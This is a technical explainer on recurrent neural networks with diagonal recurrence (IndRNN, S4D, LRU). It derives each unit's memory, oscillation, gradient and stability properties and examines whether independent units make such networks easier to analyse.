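# Recurrent networks with independent units: does diagonal recurrence make them easier to analyse?

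## What it means for recurrent units to be independent

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time: the words of a sentence, say, or the samples of a sound recording. From each step to the next it carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, which is its only memory of what came before. Each number in the list belongs to one unit (many papers call it a neuron). In the standard form, a layer of $N$ units updates its state by

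$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $W$ holds the input weights and $b$ holds a constant offset for each unit. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $U_{nm}$ of the recurrent matrix $U$ is the weight on the connection from the previous state of unit $m$ to unit $n$.

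In an ordinary network $U$ is dense, so every unit can receive the past state of every other unit. In a network with diagonal recurrence, $U$ is zero except on its diagonal, and each unit receives only its own past state and the current input. Different units combine only in the memoryless feedforward layers between recurrent layers. The main designs of this kind are the independently recurrent neural network (IndRNN, 2018), the diagonal state-space model S4D (2022) and the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU, 2023). Their designers mostly wanted faster or more stable training, but all three groups also used the word "interpretable" or a similar term, though not all in the same sense.

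### Why a dense recurrent matrix entangles the units

For a single unit, the dense update reads

$$h_{n,t} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i W_{ni}\, x_{i,t} + \sum_m U_{nm}\, h_{m,t-1} + b_n\Big).$$

Anyone who wants to know why unit $n$ is active now has to look at all $N$ units one step earlier, and the state of each of those came from all $N$ units the step before that. The growth is easiest to see without $\sigma$ and $b$. Starting from an empty state, the recurrence unrolls to

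$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} U^{t-s}\, W x_s,$$

so an input from two steps ago has passed through $U^2$. The entry of $U^2$ that links unit $m$ to unit $n$ is $\sum_k U_{nk}U_{km}$, a sum over every route from $m$ to $n$ through one intermediate unit. With 128 units there are 128 such routes over two steps, 16,384 over three, and about two million over four. A single weight $U_{nm}$ gives the influence of $m$ on $n$ over one step and very little beyond that.

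Balduzzi and Ghifary (2016), in *Strongly-Typed Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked at the same powers of the recurrent matrix and called the resulting features "tangled and uninterpretable". Their geometric argument starts from the fact that any matrix factors into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (rotation here includes reflection). Unless the two rotations cancel, the second multiplication stretches the state along different axes from the first. The sum over past inputs then adds vectors from different coordinate systems, which they compared to adding joules to volts. They granted that networks with this defect can perform very well, but said that people find them hard to reason about, as they do tangled program code. The argument also depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its state, and a change of basis makes nearly every dense linear recurrence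 diagonal.

Their remedy was an elementwise recurrence in which each unit keeps a fraction of its old state and adds a fraction of the new input. The network computes these fractions from the current input at each step, so this is an early case of an input-dependent transition.

### The IndRNN and the claim of 2018

A common way to look inside a recurrent network is to plot the output of one neuron over time. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)*, objected that in a dense network such a plot cannot settle what the neuron does, because the others have a hand in it at every step. They replaced the matrix $U$ with a vector $u$:

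$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + u \odot h_{t-1} + b), \qquad h_{n,t} = \sigma(w_n x_t + u_n h_{n,t-1} + b_n).$$

The symbol $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $w_n$ is the $n$-th row of $W$. A layer of 128 units now has 128 recurrent weights instead of 16,384. The paper describes each unit as picking a spatial pattern out of the current input through $w_n$ and aggregating it over time through $u_n$.

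Units are independent in this sense if they have no recurrent connections to one another. Given the layer's input sequence, we can compute the whole history of unit $n$ without computing any other unit in the layer, which is impossible in a dense layer. The units' states can still be strongly correlated, because every unit receives the same input vector. Two units with equal weights and equal starting states would stay identical.

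Li and colleagues also claimed that the neurons are "easy to interpret due to the independence of neurons in each layer". This is the last of five advantages they list, and the other four concern training: controllable gradients, memory over more than 5,000 steps, compatibility with ReLU, and deep stacking. Their direct support for the claim was one synthetic task, which the network could still solve with only one neuron in its second layer. *Deep Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), a longer paper by an overlapping group, repeated the claim and added that one can understand a network's memories by visualising its recurrent weights. Both papers limit the independence to units within a layer. Each neuron in the next layer receives the outputs of all the neurons in the layer below, which both papers present as the way an IndRNN captures relations between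 those neurons.

Subakan and Smaragdis (2017) had already used this equation in *Diagonal RNNs in Symbolic Music Modeling*, and had also made the recurrent matrices diagonal in two popular gated architectures. They borrowed the idea from Gaussian mixture models, where a diagonal covariance matrix often generalises better and takes less computation. Interpretability was not one of their reasons. On three of their four music datasets, the diagonal networks mostly predicted held-out pieces better than the dense ones did. On the fourth, Nottingham, the dense networks usually did slightly better.

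### Linear units with complex states

S4D and the LRU drop the activation function from the recurrence altogether. They also change the notation, because they grew out of state-space models, which come from control theory: $x$ now stands for the hidden state and $u$ for the input. In this notation a layer computes

$$x_k = \Lambda x_{k-1} + B u_k, \qquad y_k = \mathrm{Re}(C x_k) + D u_k.$$

The input $u_k$ is a list of $H$ numbers, one for each channel of the signal. The matrix $B$ maps the channels to the units, $C$ maps the units to the output $y_k$, and $D$ maps the input directly to the output. $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with complex entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$. At every step, unit $j$ multiplies its state by its eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ and adds its own weighted sum of the input channels. The magnitude of $\lambda_j$ sets how fast old inputs fade (a magnitude above 1 would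 make the state blow up), and its angle sets how far the state rotates in the complex plane at each step. The real and imaginary parts of a complex unit are two real numbers that feed into each other, so these layers keep each pair separate from the other pairs, but not the two numbers within a pair.

Unrolling the recurrence from an empty state gives $x_k = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} \Lambda^\ell B u_{k-\ell}$. With one input channel and one output, and leaving the direct path through $D$ aside, the output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the weight on the input from $\ell$ steps ago is

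$$K_\ell = \mathrm{Re} \sum_{n} C_n \lambda_n^{\ell} B_n.$$

The list $K_0, K_1, K_2, \dots$ is the layer's filter. For a single unit with $B = C = 1$ and eigenvalue 0.5, the filter is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, a fading memory. If the eigenvalue is $0.9i$ instead, the filter is 1, 0, −0.81, 0, 0.66 and so on, a damped wave with a period of four steps. These weights don't depend on the input. An IndRNN with ReLU has no such fixed filter, because an input stops affecting later states once the unit falls to zero.

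S4D and the LRU share these equations but differ in how input channels connect to states and in where their eigenvalues come from. S4D is based on S4, introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), whose recurrent matrix was diagonal plus a low-rank correction. In *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) removed the correction and kept the rest of the design. An S4 or S4D layer turns one sequence of numbers into another, and it handles $H$ channels with $H$ separate copies. In *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) describe this as a bank of independent systems. With $N$ states per copy, the layer has $HN$ states, each of which receives a single channel.

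The eigenvalues of S4D come from a continuous-time equation, $x'(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)$, with $A$ diagonal. A step size $\Delta$ converts this equation into a recurrence. Under one standard rule, the eigenvalue of unit $n$ is $\lambda_n = e^{\Delta a_n}$, where $a_n$ is the $n$-th diagonal entry of $A$. One recommended initialization is $a_n = -\tfrac12 + i\pi n$, which with $\Delta = 0.001$ gives every eigenvalue a magnitude of about 0.9995 and gives the units different frequencies. The units of a channel share one $\Delta$, so changing $\Delta$ during training shifts all their eigenvalues together, even though the units do not interact when the network runs.

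*Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) derives the LRU from an ordinary dense recurrent network rather than from a continuous-time equation. It alters the network step by step, first removing the activation function from the recurrence and then making the recurrent matrix diagonal. Training adjusts the magnitude and angle of each eigenvalue directly, in a form that keeps the magnitude below 1. A trainable factor also scales each unit's input. It starts at $\sqrt{1-|\lambda_j|^2}$, about 0.14 for a magnitude of 0.99, so that slowly fading units do not reach much larger values than the rest. The LRU's $B$ and $C$ are both dense, so every unit receives a mixture of all the channels and every output channel draws on all the units.

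The difference in wiring matters more for analysis. Orvieto and colleagues untied the parameters that $\Delta$ links in S4D, and accuracy did not fall. This suggests that the continuous-time origin is mainly a way to set up the training.

| | IndRNN | S4D | LRU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of one unit | a real number | a complex number | a complex number |
| What one unit receives | all input channels | one channel | all input channels |
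| Activation function in the recurrence | yes, usually ReLU | no | no |
| What training adjusts | the recurrent weight itself | continuous-time parameters and a step size | magnitude and angle of the eigenvalue |
| Where units first meet | the input weights of the next layer | the sum over one channel's units | the output matrix $C$ |

### One block, and where the units meet

A recurrent layer of this kind is always combined with other operations. *It's Raw! Audio Generation with State-Space Models* (2022) lists them for an S4 network, and S4D can take the place of the S4 layer. The block first normalises its input, a signal with $H$ channels. The recurrent layer then runs over the whole sequence, and an activation function acts on each channel of the result. Next, a mixing layer multiplies by a matrix to form new channels as weighted sums of the old ones, and a skip connection adds the block's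 original input. The second half of that design has no recurrence. It consists of another normalisation, an expansion to twice as many channels, an activation function, a contraction to the original number and another skip connection. Every operation except the recurrent layer processes each time step separately.

The LRU network is built from the same block of normalisation, recurrence, mixing layer and skip connection, repeated six times. Its mixing layer is usually a gated linear unit, which multiplies one weighted sum of the channels by a number between 0 and 1 computed from another weighted sum. For the benchmark's hardest task, Orvieto and colleagues used a gate with one fewer linear map, following Smith and colleagues, who had argued that a dense $C$ already mixes the channels. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) still describes S4 as a stack of state-space layers, each followed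 by a pointwise nonlinearity and a linear transformation. An IndRNN has a simpler basic block, made up of input weights, the recurrence with ReLU, and optional normalisation. The input weights of the next block mix the channels.

The units in an S4D block do not interact inside the recurrence. At its output, the units of each channel add up to a single number, and anything that reads the layer's output receives only that sum. The mixing layer combines the channels. Layer normalisation, where a network uses it, also mixes them slightly, because it rescales each channel by a mean and a spread taken over all of them. The skip connection adds each channel of the block's input to the same channel of its output, so it does not mix channels.

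So the input to each unit in the second block depends on the current and past states of many units in the first. Influence runs only upwards, and no unit in the first recurrent layer is affected by the state of another. This changes when a network generates text or sound, because it takes its own output as its next input, which creates a loop from every unit, through the mixing layers, back to the first layer.

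### Three things "analysable" can mean

Interpretability claims about these networks conflate at least three achievements. The first is describing a unit's behaviour over time, so that we can calculate its state at any later step from its input. The second is identifying the unit's role, such as counting open brackets or storing the last number that a marker flagged. The third and most ambitious is explaining how the whole network gets from the input sequence to its answer.

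Succeeding at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose a unit in the fourth block of an LRU network has the eigenvalue 0.99. Its state is a running total in which each input fades to about 37 per cent of its weight after 100 steps (its time constant). This fully describes the unit's behaviour, but not what its inputs represent. The unit's row of $B$ forms a weighted sum of channels that three earlier blocks have already assembled from other units. Even a complete list of roles would not explain how the mixing layers turn the units' outputs into a decision. Conversely, someone might explain a network's computation in terms of combinations of units even if no single unit has a clear role.

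When Gu and colleagues call S4D's filter interpretable, they are referring to its behaviour over time. Li and colleagues also wanted to understand each neuron's role, and complained that in dense networks one cannot tell "what patterns each neuron responds to". However, their argument from how the neurons are connected addresses the neurons' behaviour rather than their roles.

One view is that independence makes a network easier to analyse because it separates memory from the mixing of information across units, which a dense network does together. The recurrent layers hold the memory, and each of their units can be analysed as a problem of size one. The mixing layers have no memory, so any method for studying ordinary feedforward networks applies to them. An analyst can therefore study one unit at a time, then one mixing layer at a time, and for linear designs can also use the established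 theory of linear systems. Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger (2024), in *State Space Models as Foundation Models*, see ample room for that theory to help explain large models.

The opposing view is that diagonal recurrence only moves the entanglement to other parts of the network. If a task requires different quantities to interact and the recurrent matrix cannot combine them, the input weights, the output matrix and the mixing layers have to. Subakan and Smaragdis pointed out in 2017 that a diagonal network can still model links between dimensions through its input projection and its dense output layer. These surrounding operations also have the least theory behind them. Amo Alonso and colleagues write that the choice and design of these operations "is not well-understood", and that designers often keep whichever version performs best. On this view, a single unit is simple because the hard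 part of the network lies outside it, and anyone who wants to identify the unit's role must still trace its inputs and outputs through layers that connect it to all the others.

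## What can be derived for one unit on its own

A unit that receives nothing from its neighbours can be analysed as a problem in one variable, which often has an exact solution. For a linear unit, the solution gives how long the unit retains past input and how fast it oscillates. For an IndRNN unit, it gives the gradient used in training, the number of stable states and whether the unit can oscillate. These results require only the unit's own weights and an assumption about its input.

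### A linear unit's memory and rhythm

Let $v_k$ be the total input that a linear unit receives at step $k$, after its input weights have combined the channels. The update is $x_k = \lambda x_{k-1} + v_k$. Unrolling it gives an input from $\ell$ steps ago the weight $\lambda^\ell$, so the unit's filter is the list of these powers. With magnitude $r$ and angle $\theta$, the eigenvalue is $\lambda = re^{i\theta}$, and

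$$\lambda^\ell = r^\ell(\cos \ell\theta + i \sin \ell\theta).$$

The factor $r^\ell$ shrinks the old input, and the bracket rotates it. The time constant $\tau$ is the number of steps it takes this factor to fall to $1/e$, or about 37 per cent. Taking logarithms of $r^\tau = 1/e$ gives $\tau = -1/\ln r = -1/\ln|\lambda|$. The rotation completes a full turn when $\ell\theta$ reaches $2\pi$, so the period is $2\pi/\theta$ steps.

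For $\lambda = 0.99$ the logarithm is about −0.01005, and the time constant is about 99.5 steps. The angle is zero, so the filter fades without oscillating.

For $\lambda = 0.95e^{i\pi/6}$, the period is 12 steps and the time constant is about 19.5. The real part of the filter runs 1, 0.82, 0.45, 0, −0.41, −0.67, −0.74, and returns to a positive peak of 0.54 after 12 steps. The unit responds selectively to inputs that match its period. A constant input of 1 brings its state to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which has a magnitude of about 2. A wave of the same height with a period of 12 steps builds the state up to a magnitude of about 10, because the remains of earlier crests have rotated into line with each new crest when it arrives.

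Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in Time* that a real eigenvalue can only make the state decay or flip its sign, whereas a complex one also stores a phase, which lets the unit respond to periodic structure. When Gu and colleagues initialised S4D with real eigenvalues, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on images read pixel by pixel and about 10 on spoken words. That version also had different decay rates, so the missing rotation may not account for the whole loss. A cleaner test kept the decay rates unchanged and multiplied all the starting frequencies by 100 or by 0.01. Accuracy on the images fell by 7 to 8 points in both cases.

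Orvieto and colleagues had the same problem on their hardest task, where sequences are about 16,000 steps long. When the starting angles could be anywhere on the circle, the network stayed at chance on test data even after they normalised the inputs to the units. Restricting the starting angles to at most $\pi/10$, which means periods of at least 20 steps, raised accuracy to 94.2 per cent.

S4D stores continuous-time parameters, so an analyst has to convert them before reading them in steps. Take the eigenvalue $-\tfrac12 + i\pi$ from the initialization $a_n = -\tfrac12 + i\pi n$, known as S4D-Lin, with a step size of 0.01. The exponential rule gives

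$$\lambda = e^{0.01(-1/2 + i\pi)} = e^{-0.005}\, e^{0.01\pi i}.$$

The time constant is $1/0.005 = 200$ steps, and the period is $2\pi/(0.01\pi) = 200$ steps. In general, unit $n$ starts with a time constant of $2/\Delta$ and a period of $2/(n\Delta)$. All the units of a channel therefore start with the same decay rate, and unit $n$ completes $n$ cycles in one time constant. S4D draws its initial step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, so the initial time constants range from 2,000 down to 20 steps.

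The conversion can hide the rotation of fast units. With $\Delta = 0.1$, unit 20 makes one full turn per step, so it is indistinguishable from a unit that doesn't rotate. The bilinear rule, the other standard conversion rule, avoids this. It gives nearly the same values for the slow unit above, but it lengthens the periods and time constants of the fast ones.

These are all initial values, and the filters of trained S4D models have to be measured. A layer with a slow unit may still have a short memory, because two units with nearly equal eigenvalues and opposite output weights almost cancel each other out.

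### How the LRU keeps every unit stable

A magnitude only slightly above 1 is enough to ruin a linear unit. At 1.01, an input from 1,000 steps ago would count about 21,000 times as much as the current one. The LRU rules this out through the form of its parameters. It does not train $\lambda$ directly but computes it from two real numbers:

$$\lambda = \exp(-\exp(\nu) + i\theta), \qquad |\lambda| = e^{-e^{\nu}}.$$

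$e^\nu$ is positive for every value of $\nu$, so the magnitude lies strictly between 0 and 1, and training cannot make the unit unstable by changing $\nu$.

The same form makes $\nu$ easy to interpret. Substituting the magnitude into the formula for the time constant gives $\tau = e^{-\nu}$, so $\nu$ is minus the logarithm of the unit's time constant. A value of −4.6 gives a time constant of about 99.5 steps, as for the eigenvalue 0.99 above, and lowering $\nu$ by 0.69 doubles it. The final version of the LRU also trains the logarithm of the angle, and lowering that by 0.69 doubles the period.

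Orvieto and colleagues compared two forms of $\lambda$ on Pathfinder, a task in which the network reads an image pixel by pixel and has to relate distant parts of it. Accuracy was 65.4 per cent with $\lambda = \exp(-\nu + i\theta)$, which permits unstable values, and 93.5 per cent with the stable form. Gu and colleagues, however, found hardly any difference between constrained and unconstrained decay rates in S4D on tasks with sequences of fixed length. They still recommend the constraint, because a network that generates text or sound may run for any number of steps.

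Stable here means that the state stays bounded, but the bound can be large. If no input exceeds 1 in size, the state cannot exceed $1/(1-r)$, which is 100 when the magnitude $r$ is 0.99.

### The gradient of an IndRNN unit

Training a network requires its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each parameter. For a recurrent unit, the critical factor is how strongly its state at an early step $t$ still affects its state at a later step $T$. An IndRNN unit computes $h_t = \sigma(z_t)$ with $z_t = u h_{t-1} + c_t$, where $c_t$ collects the weighted input and the offset. By the chain rule, one step contributes the factor $u\,\sigma'(z)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function, and the steps multiply:

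$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_t} = u^{T-t} \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \sigma'(z_k).$$

In a dense network, every factor is a matrix, and the size of the product depends mainly on the eigenvalues of $U$. Li and colleagues point out that small changes to a matrix's entries can change its eigenvalues greatly. With independent units, the first factor is a power of one number, which the designer can limit directly.

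The remaining factors are simple for common activation functions. ReLU has a slope of 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is off, so the gradient is exactly $u^{T-t}$ if the unit stays active throughout and zero if it switches off at any step. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the gradient's magnitude is at most $|u|^{T-t}$.

Keeping $|u|$ at or below $\gamma^{1/T}$ is enough to stop the gradient from growing beyond a factor $\gamma$ over $T$ steps. Li and colleagues chose $\gamma = 2$ for the adding problem, in which the network reads a long list of numbers and must return the sum of the two that a second list marks. For 5,000 steps the limit is $2^{1/5000}$, or about 1.00014. A unit that stays active and has to retain at least half of its gradient over 5,000 steps also needs a weight of at least 0.99986. Over the same number of steps, a weight of 1.001 multiplies the gradient by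 about 148, and a weight of 0.999 leaves less than 1 per cent of it.

The upper limit allows weights slightly above 1, which the LRU's parameters exclude. Under a constant positive input, the activation of a ReLU unit with such a weight grows without bound. This growth is harmless over 5,000 steps, but the limit is suitable only when the designer knows the sequence length in advance.

### What a nonlinear unit can do under constant input

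An IndRNN unit has no fixed filter, so eigenvalues and periods do not describe it. If the input stays constant, however, the unit applies the same function at every step,

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t), \qquad f(h) = \sigma(uh + c),$$

and the theory of one-dimensional maps applies. Neither tanh nor ReLU ever decreases, so the sign of $u$ alone determines whether $f$ goes up or down.

Suppose $u$ is positive, so that $f$ is non-decreasing. If $h_1 \ge h_0$, then $f(h_1) \ge f(h_0)$, which means $h_2 \ge h_1$. The same argument applies at every later step, so the state never decreases. Likewise, if $h_1 \le h_0$, the state never increases. The unit therefore cannot oscillate. A tanh unit's state stays between −1 and 1, so it must converge to a fixed value. A ReLU unit's state either converges or grows without bound.

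If $u$ is negative, $f$ is decreasing, but applying it twice gives an increasing function. The states at even steps therefore move in one direction only, as do the states at odd steps, and each sequence converges. If both reach the same value, the unit comes to rest. Otherwise it ends up alternating between two values. For example, a tanh unit with $u = -1.5$ and no constant input ends up alternating between about 0.86 and −0.86 from almost any starting point. Under constant input, no IndRNN unit can settle into a cycle of three or more steps, so it cannot reproduce even the damped 12-step wave of the complex unit above. That unit consists of two real numbers that feed into each other, a kind of connection that an IndRNN leaves out.

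The argument depends on the exact form of the unit. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) describes a single self-connected neuron with a decay term separate from its self-weight. Its map can increase over one range of states and decrease over another, and the neuron can become chaotic through repeated period doubling. A unit with only one variable can therefore behave in complex ways, and an IndRNN unit behaves simply because $f$ is monotonic.

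#### Two stable states

A tanh unit can do one thing that no stable linear unit can: hold a value indefinitely without drift. Take $u = 1.5$. A fixed value $h$ must satisfy $h = \tanh(1.5h + c)$, and solving for the constant input gives

$$c = \operatorname{artanh}(h) - 1.5h,$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Each $h$ between −1 and 1 is thus a fixed value for exactly one $c$. Going the other way, one $c$ can have several fixed values, because the curve rises, falls and rises again. Its slope is $1/(1-h^2) - 1.5$, which is zero at $h^2 = 1/3$, or $h \approx \pm 0.577$. At these two turning points $c$ is about −0.21 and +0.21. For any constant input between them, the unit has three fixed values.

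A fixed value is stable if $f$ shrinks small disturbances around it. This happens when the slope there, $1.5(1-h^2)$, is less than 1, which means $h^2 > 1/3$. The two outer values are stable and the middle one is not. With $c = 0$, the middle value is 0 and the outer values are about ±0.86.

Such a unit works as a switch. If it is resting at −0.86 with $c = 0$, an input of 1 for a single step raises the state to about −0.28, and the state then falls back to −0.86. An input of 2 for a single step raises the state to about 0.61, and the state then continues to 0.86 and stays there. Near either resting value, a disturbance shrinks to about 39 per cent of its size at each step. Someone who measured only this recovery would conclude that the unit forgets within a step or two, although it can store one bit indefinitely.

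In a linear unit whose recurrent weight $u$ has magnitude below 1, the difference between any two starting states shrinks to zero over time, whatever the input. ReLU units don't have two separate stable states either. With $u = 1$ and $c = 0$, a ReLU unit keeps any non-negative number, which is useful for running totals, but it doesn't correct disturbances, so errors add up.

Some of this analysis still holds when the input varies. Suppose two copies of a unit receive the same inputs but start from different states. The slopes of tanh and ReLU never exceed 1, so when $|u| < 1$, each step multiplies the difference between the two states by at most $|u|$. For a nonlinear unit, $-1/\ln|u|$ is therefore an upper limit on the length of its memory rather than the exact length.

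### Exact gradients without storing the past

Backpropagation through time, the usual way to train a recurrent network, stores the whole sequence of states and then works backwards through it, so its memory use grows with the length of the sequence. Real-time recurrent learning instead works forwards, updating at each step a record of how every unit's state depends on every parameter, and never returns to earlier inputs. In a dense layer with $n$ units, each of the $n^2$ recurrent weights can affect all $n$ states, so the record needs about $n^3$ numbers, or about two million for 128 units. Updating them takes on the order of $n^4$ operations per step.

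Zucchet, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Online learning of long-range dependencies*, used independent units to remove most of that record. The eigenvalue of one LRU unit never affects the state of another unit in the same layer, so all the entries that link them are zero. What remains obeys its own small recurrence. Let $e_k$ be the derivative of the state with respect to $\lambda$, and $g_k$ its derivative with respect to the weight on one input channel $u_k$. Differentiating the update with the product rule gives

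$$e_k = \lambda e_{k-1} + x_{k-1}, \qquad g_k = \lambda g_{k-1} + u_k.$$

Each parameter needs one extra complex number, which the unit can update from quantities it already has. A layer with 128 units and 128 input channels needs 16,512 of these numbers. The algorithm computes the gradient by multiplying them by the current error at each unit and adding up the results over time. For a single layer, the gradient is exact, and the algorithm needs as little as twice the memory and computation of running the network.

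The derivatives are exact only if the parameters stay fixed during the sequence. A learner that updates the parameters at every step carries forward derivatives that were computed with old values. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls these derivatives stale, though the method still converges if the learning rate is small.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that the diagonal form helped them see what training did. On a task that required the network to repeat a sequence of bit patterns, ordinary backpropagation moved units whose magnitudes were already close to 1 even closer to it. These units were mostly in the first layer, and the others hardly changed. One could also follow the eigenvalues of the whole matrix in a dense network, but they would not belong to particular units.

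### Why long memories are sensitive to train

A stable unit can still be very hard to train. If $\lambda$ changes slightly, the weight $\lambda^\ell$ on an old input changes at the rate $\ell\lambda^{\ell-1}$. For $\lambda = 0.99$ and an input from 100 steps ago, that rate is about 37. The effects of all past inputs add up, and Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call the result the curse of memory. For a real eigenvalue and random inputs that have variance 1 and are uncorrelated over time, their formulas become

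$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \frac{1}{1-\lambda^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{dx}{d\lambda}\Big)^2\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Close to 1, a tenfold increase in the time constant makes the mean square of the state ten times larger and that of its sensitivity a thousand times larger. Correlated inputs make both worse. The dynamics remain stable throughout, so this is a different problem from the exploding gradients that a limit on $|u|$ or $|\lambda|$ prevents.

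The LRU's parameters counteract most of it. When $|\lambda|$ is near 1, a small change in $\nu$ changes $|\lambda|$ by only about $1-|\lambda|$ times as much, and the input scaling of $\sqrt{1-|\lambda|^2}$ reduces the state. The table applies the formulas to three values of $|\lambda|$. Its last two columns include the input scaling and treat it as fixed.

| Magnitude of λ | Mean square of the state | Squared sensitivity to λ | Squared sensitivity to ν, scaled input | Squared sensitivity to the angle, scaled input |
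| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 264 | 0.45 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 251,000 | 0.50 | 4,900 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 250 million | 0.50 | 499,000 |

The sensitivity to $\nu$ hardly depends on the length of the unit's memory, but the sensitivity to the angle grows with it. A small error in the angle rotates an input from $\ell$ steps ago by $\ell$ times that error, and a unit with a long memory retains inputs from many steps ago. Zucchet and Orvieto considered making the angle's parameterisation depend on the magnitude to even out the sensitivity, but found that this hurts learning.

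Dense linear networks have the same curse, and diagonal recurrence does not remove it. Each entry of a dense recurrent matrix typically affects all the eigenvalues, so every entry is sensitive, whereas in a diagonal network the sensitivity is concentrated on the eigenvalues themselves. This suits Adam, a widely used optimizer that sets a separate step size for each parameter, because it can take small steps for the few sensitive parameters and larger ones for the rest.

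Zucchet and Orvieto trained networks with 64 hidden units to imitate randomly drawn linear systems with 10. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) clearly outperformed a dense linear network when the systems had long memories, with about a tenth of the parameters. They then changed the dense network into an LRU one feature at a time. Most of the gain came from making the recurrent matrix block-diagonal with blocks of two units, though blocks of four were also enough. Complex numbers, input scaling and the exponential form added less. In networks with four hidden units, they computed the curvature of the error in each direction around the best solution. The dense and diagonal networks had almost the same curvatures, but in the diagonal one the directions of highest curvature lined up with a few individual parameters.

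Even within one layer, this separation is limited, because the output sums the units' states and the best value for one eigenvalue therefore depends on the others. Zucchet and Orvieto found that the steep directions of the loss spread over more parameters when the eigenvalues lie close together or when units are added. Slow units in a wide layer are therefore less independent during training, even though they do not affect each other's states.

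### Where the input comes from

All of these derivations take the unit's input as given. This is reasonable in the first recurrent layer, where the input is the data or a fixed transformation of it. In higher layers, the input comes from other layers that also carry state from earlier time steps.

Stacking recurrent layers removes the memory savings for exact online gradients. A parameter in the first layer affects every unit in the second, so the record of how each parameter affects each unit is no longer mostly zeros, and Zucchet and colleagues would again need memory that grows with $n^3$. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, likewise restrict the savings to a single recurrent layer. To keep the method practical, Zucchet and colleagues passed only the current error down through the layers and ignored the effect of a lower unit's state on later errors. The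 gradient remains exact for the last recurrent layer and everything above it. Below that layer it is approximate, and it matched the true gradient less closely as they added layers.

On images read pixel by pixel, their networks reached 68.3 per cent accuracy with the approximation, against 79.2 with full backpropagation through time and 54.8 with a method that ignores the past. On ListOps, where the network evaluates nested lists of operations on numbers, the figures were 35.0, 39.1 and 32.1 per cent, in the same order. The approximation is useful, but it loses a good part of the exact gradient's advantage.

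Memory shows the same dependence more simply. Suppose one linear unit feeds its output into another, and both have the eigenvalue 0.99. Each unit's own filter fades from the first step, with a time constant of 99.5 steps. The filter from the data to the second unit is $(\ell+1)\,0.99^\ell$, which grows for about 100 steps, up to 37 times its initial value, before fading. This growth cannot be predicted from the second unit's eigenvalue alone. If an activation function sits between the two units, as in S4D and LRU networks, there is in general no fixed filter from the data to the second unit, and the effect of an old input depends on the rest of the sequence.

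## Equivalence proofs: where the connections of a dense network go

A change of basis turns nearly every dense linear recurrence into a diagonal one with exactly the same outputs, and the proof shows where each connection of the dense network ends up.

### Absorbing the change of basis

Take a dense linear layer in state-space notation, leaving out the direct path $D$, which never touches the state:

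$$x_k = A x_{k-1} + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k.$$

Suppose that $A = Q\Lambda Q^{-1}$ with $\Lambda$ diagonal. The columns of $Q$ are the eigenvectors of $A$, the directions in which $A$ only multiplies a state by a number. Those numbers are the eigenvalues, and they form the diagonal of $\Lambda$. Define new coordinates $z_k = Q^{-1}x_k$ and multiply the update by $Q^{-1}$:

$$z_k = \Lambda z_{k-1} + (Q^{-1}B)\,u_k, \qquad y_k = (CQ)\,z_k.$$

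The recurrence is now diagonal. $Q^{-1}$ is now part of the input weights, and $Q$ is part of the output matrix or, if the next layer reads the state directly, of that layer's input weights. The filter is unchanged, because the inner factors cancel in $CA^\ell B = (CQ)\Lambda^\ell(Q^{-1}B)$. Orvieto and colleagues use this step to derive the LRU, although their formula for the new output matrix mistakenly inverts $Q$.

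For example, suppose two units each keep 0.7 of their own state and receive 0.2 of the other's. Each step multiplies their sum by 0.9 and their difference by 0.5, so these behave as two independent units. The sum unit receives the sum of the old inputs and the difference unit receives their difference. To recover an old state, the next layer has to add or subtract the two units and halve the result. Without the connection, both factors would be 0.7. The weight of 0.2 therefore determines the gap between these factors, which are the eigenvalues, and the mixing before and after the recurrence reflects which units were connected.

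Gupta, Mehta and Berant (2022), in *Simplifying and Understanding State Space Models with Diagonal Linear RNNs*, state the result as a proposition for layers with one input and one output. If $A$ is diagonalisable over the complex numbers, a diagonal linear network with the same number of units computes the same map, even with all its input weights fixed at 1. Writing out the filter shows why:

$$K_\ell = CQ\Lambda^\ell Q^{-1}B = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i^\ell, \qquad w_i = (CQ)_i\,(Q^{-1}B)_i.$$

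Only the eigenvalues and the products $w_i$ affect the output. For 128 units, that is 256 complex numbers, compared with 16,640 real numbers in the dense layer. Most of the dense layer's numbers only determine the coordinates in which it stores its state. Part of the entanglement in a dense linear network therefore comes from the choice of coordinates, and an analyst can remove it after training by diagonalising the recurrent matrix. With many input and output channels, more of the mixing remains, because each unit has a row of input weights and a column of output weights that no change of coordinates can remove.

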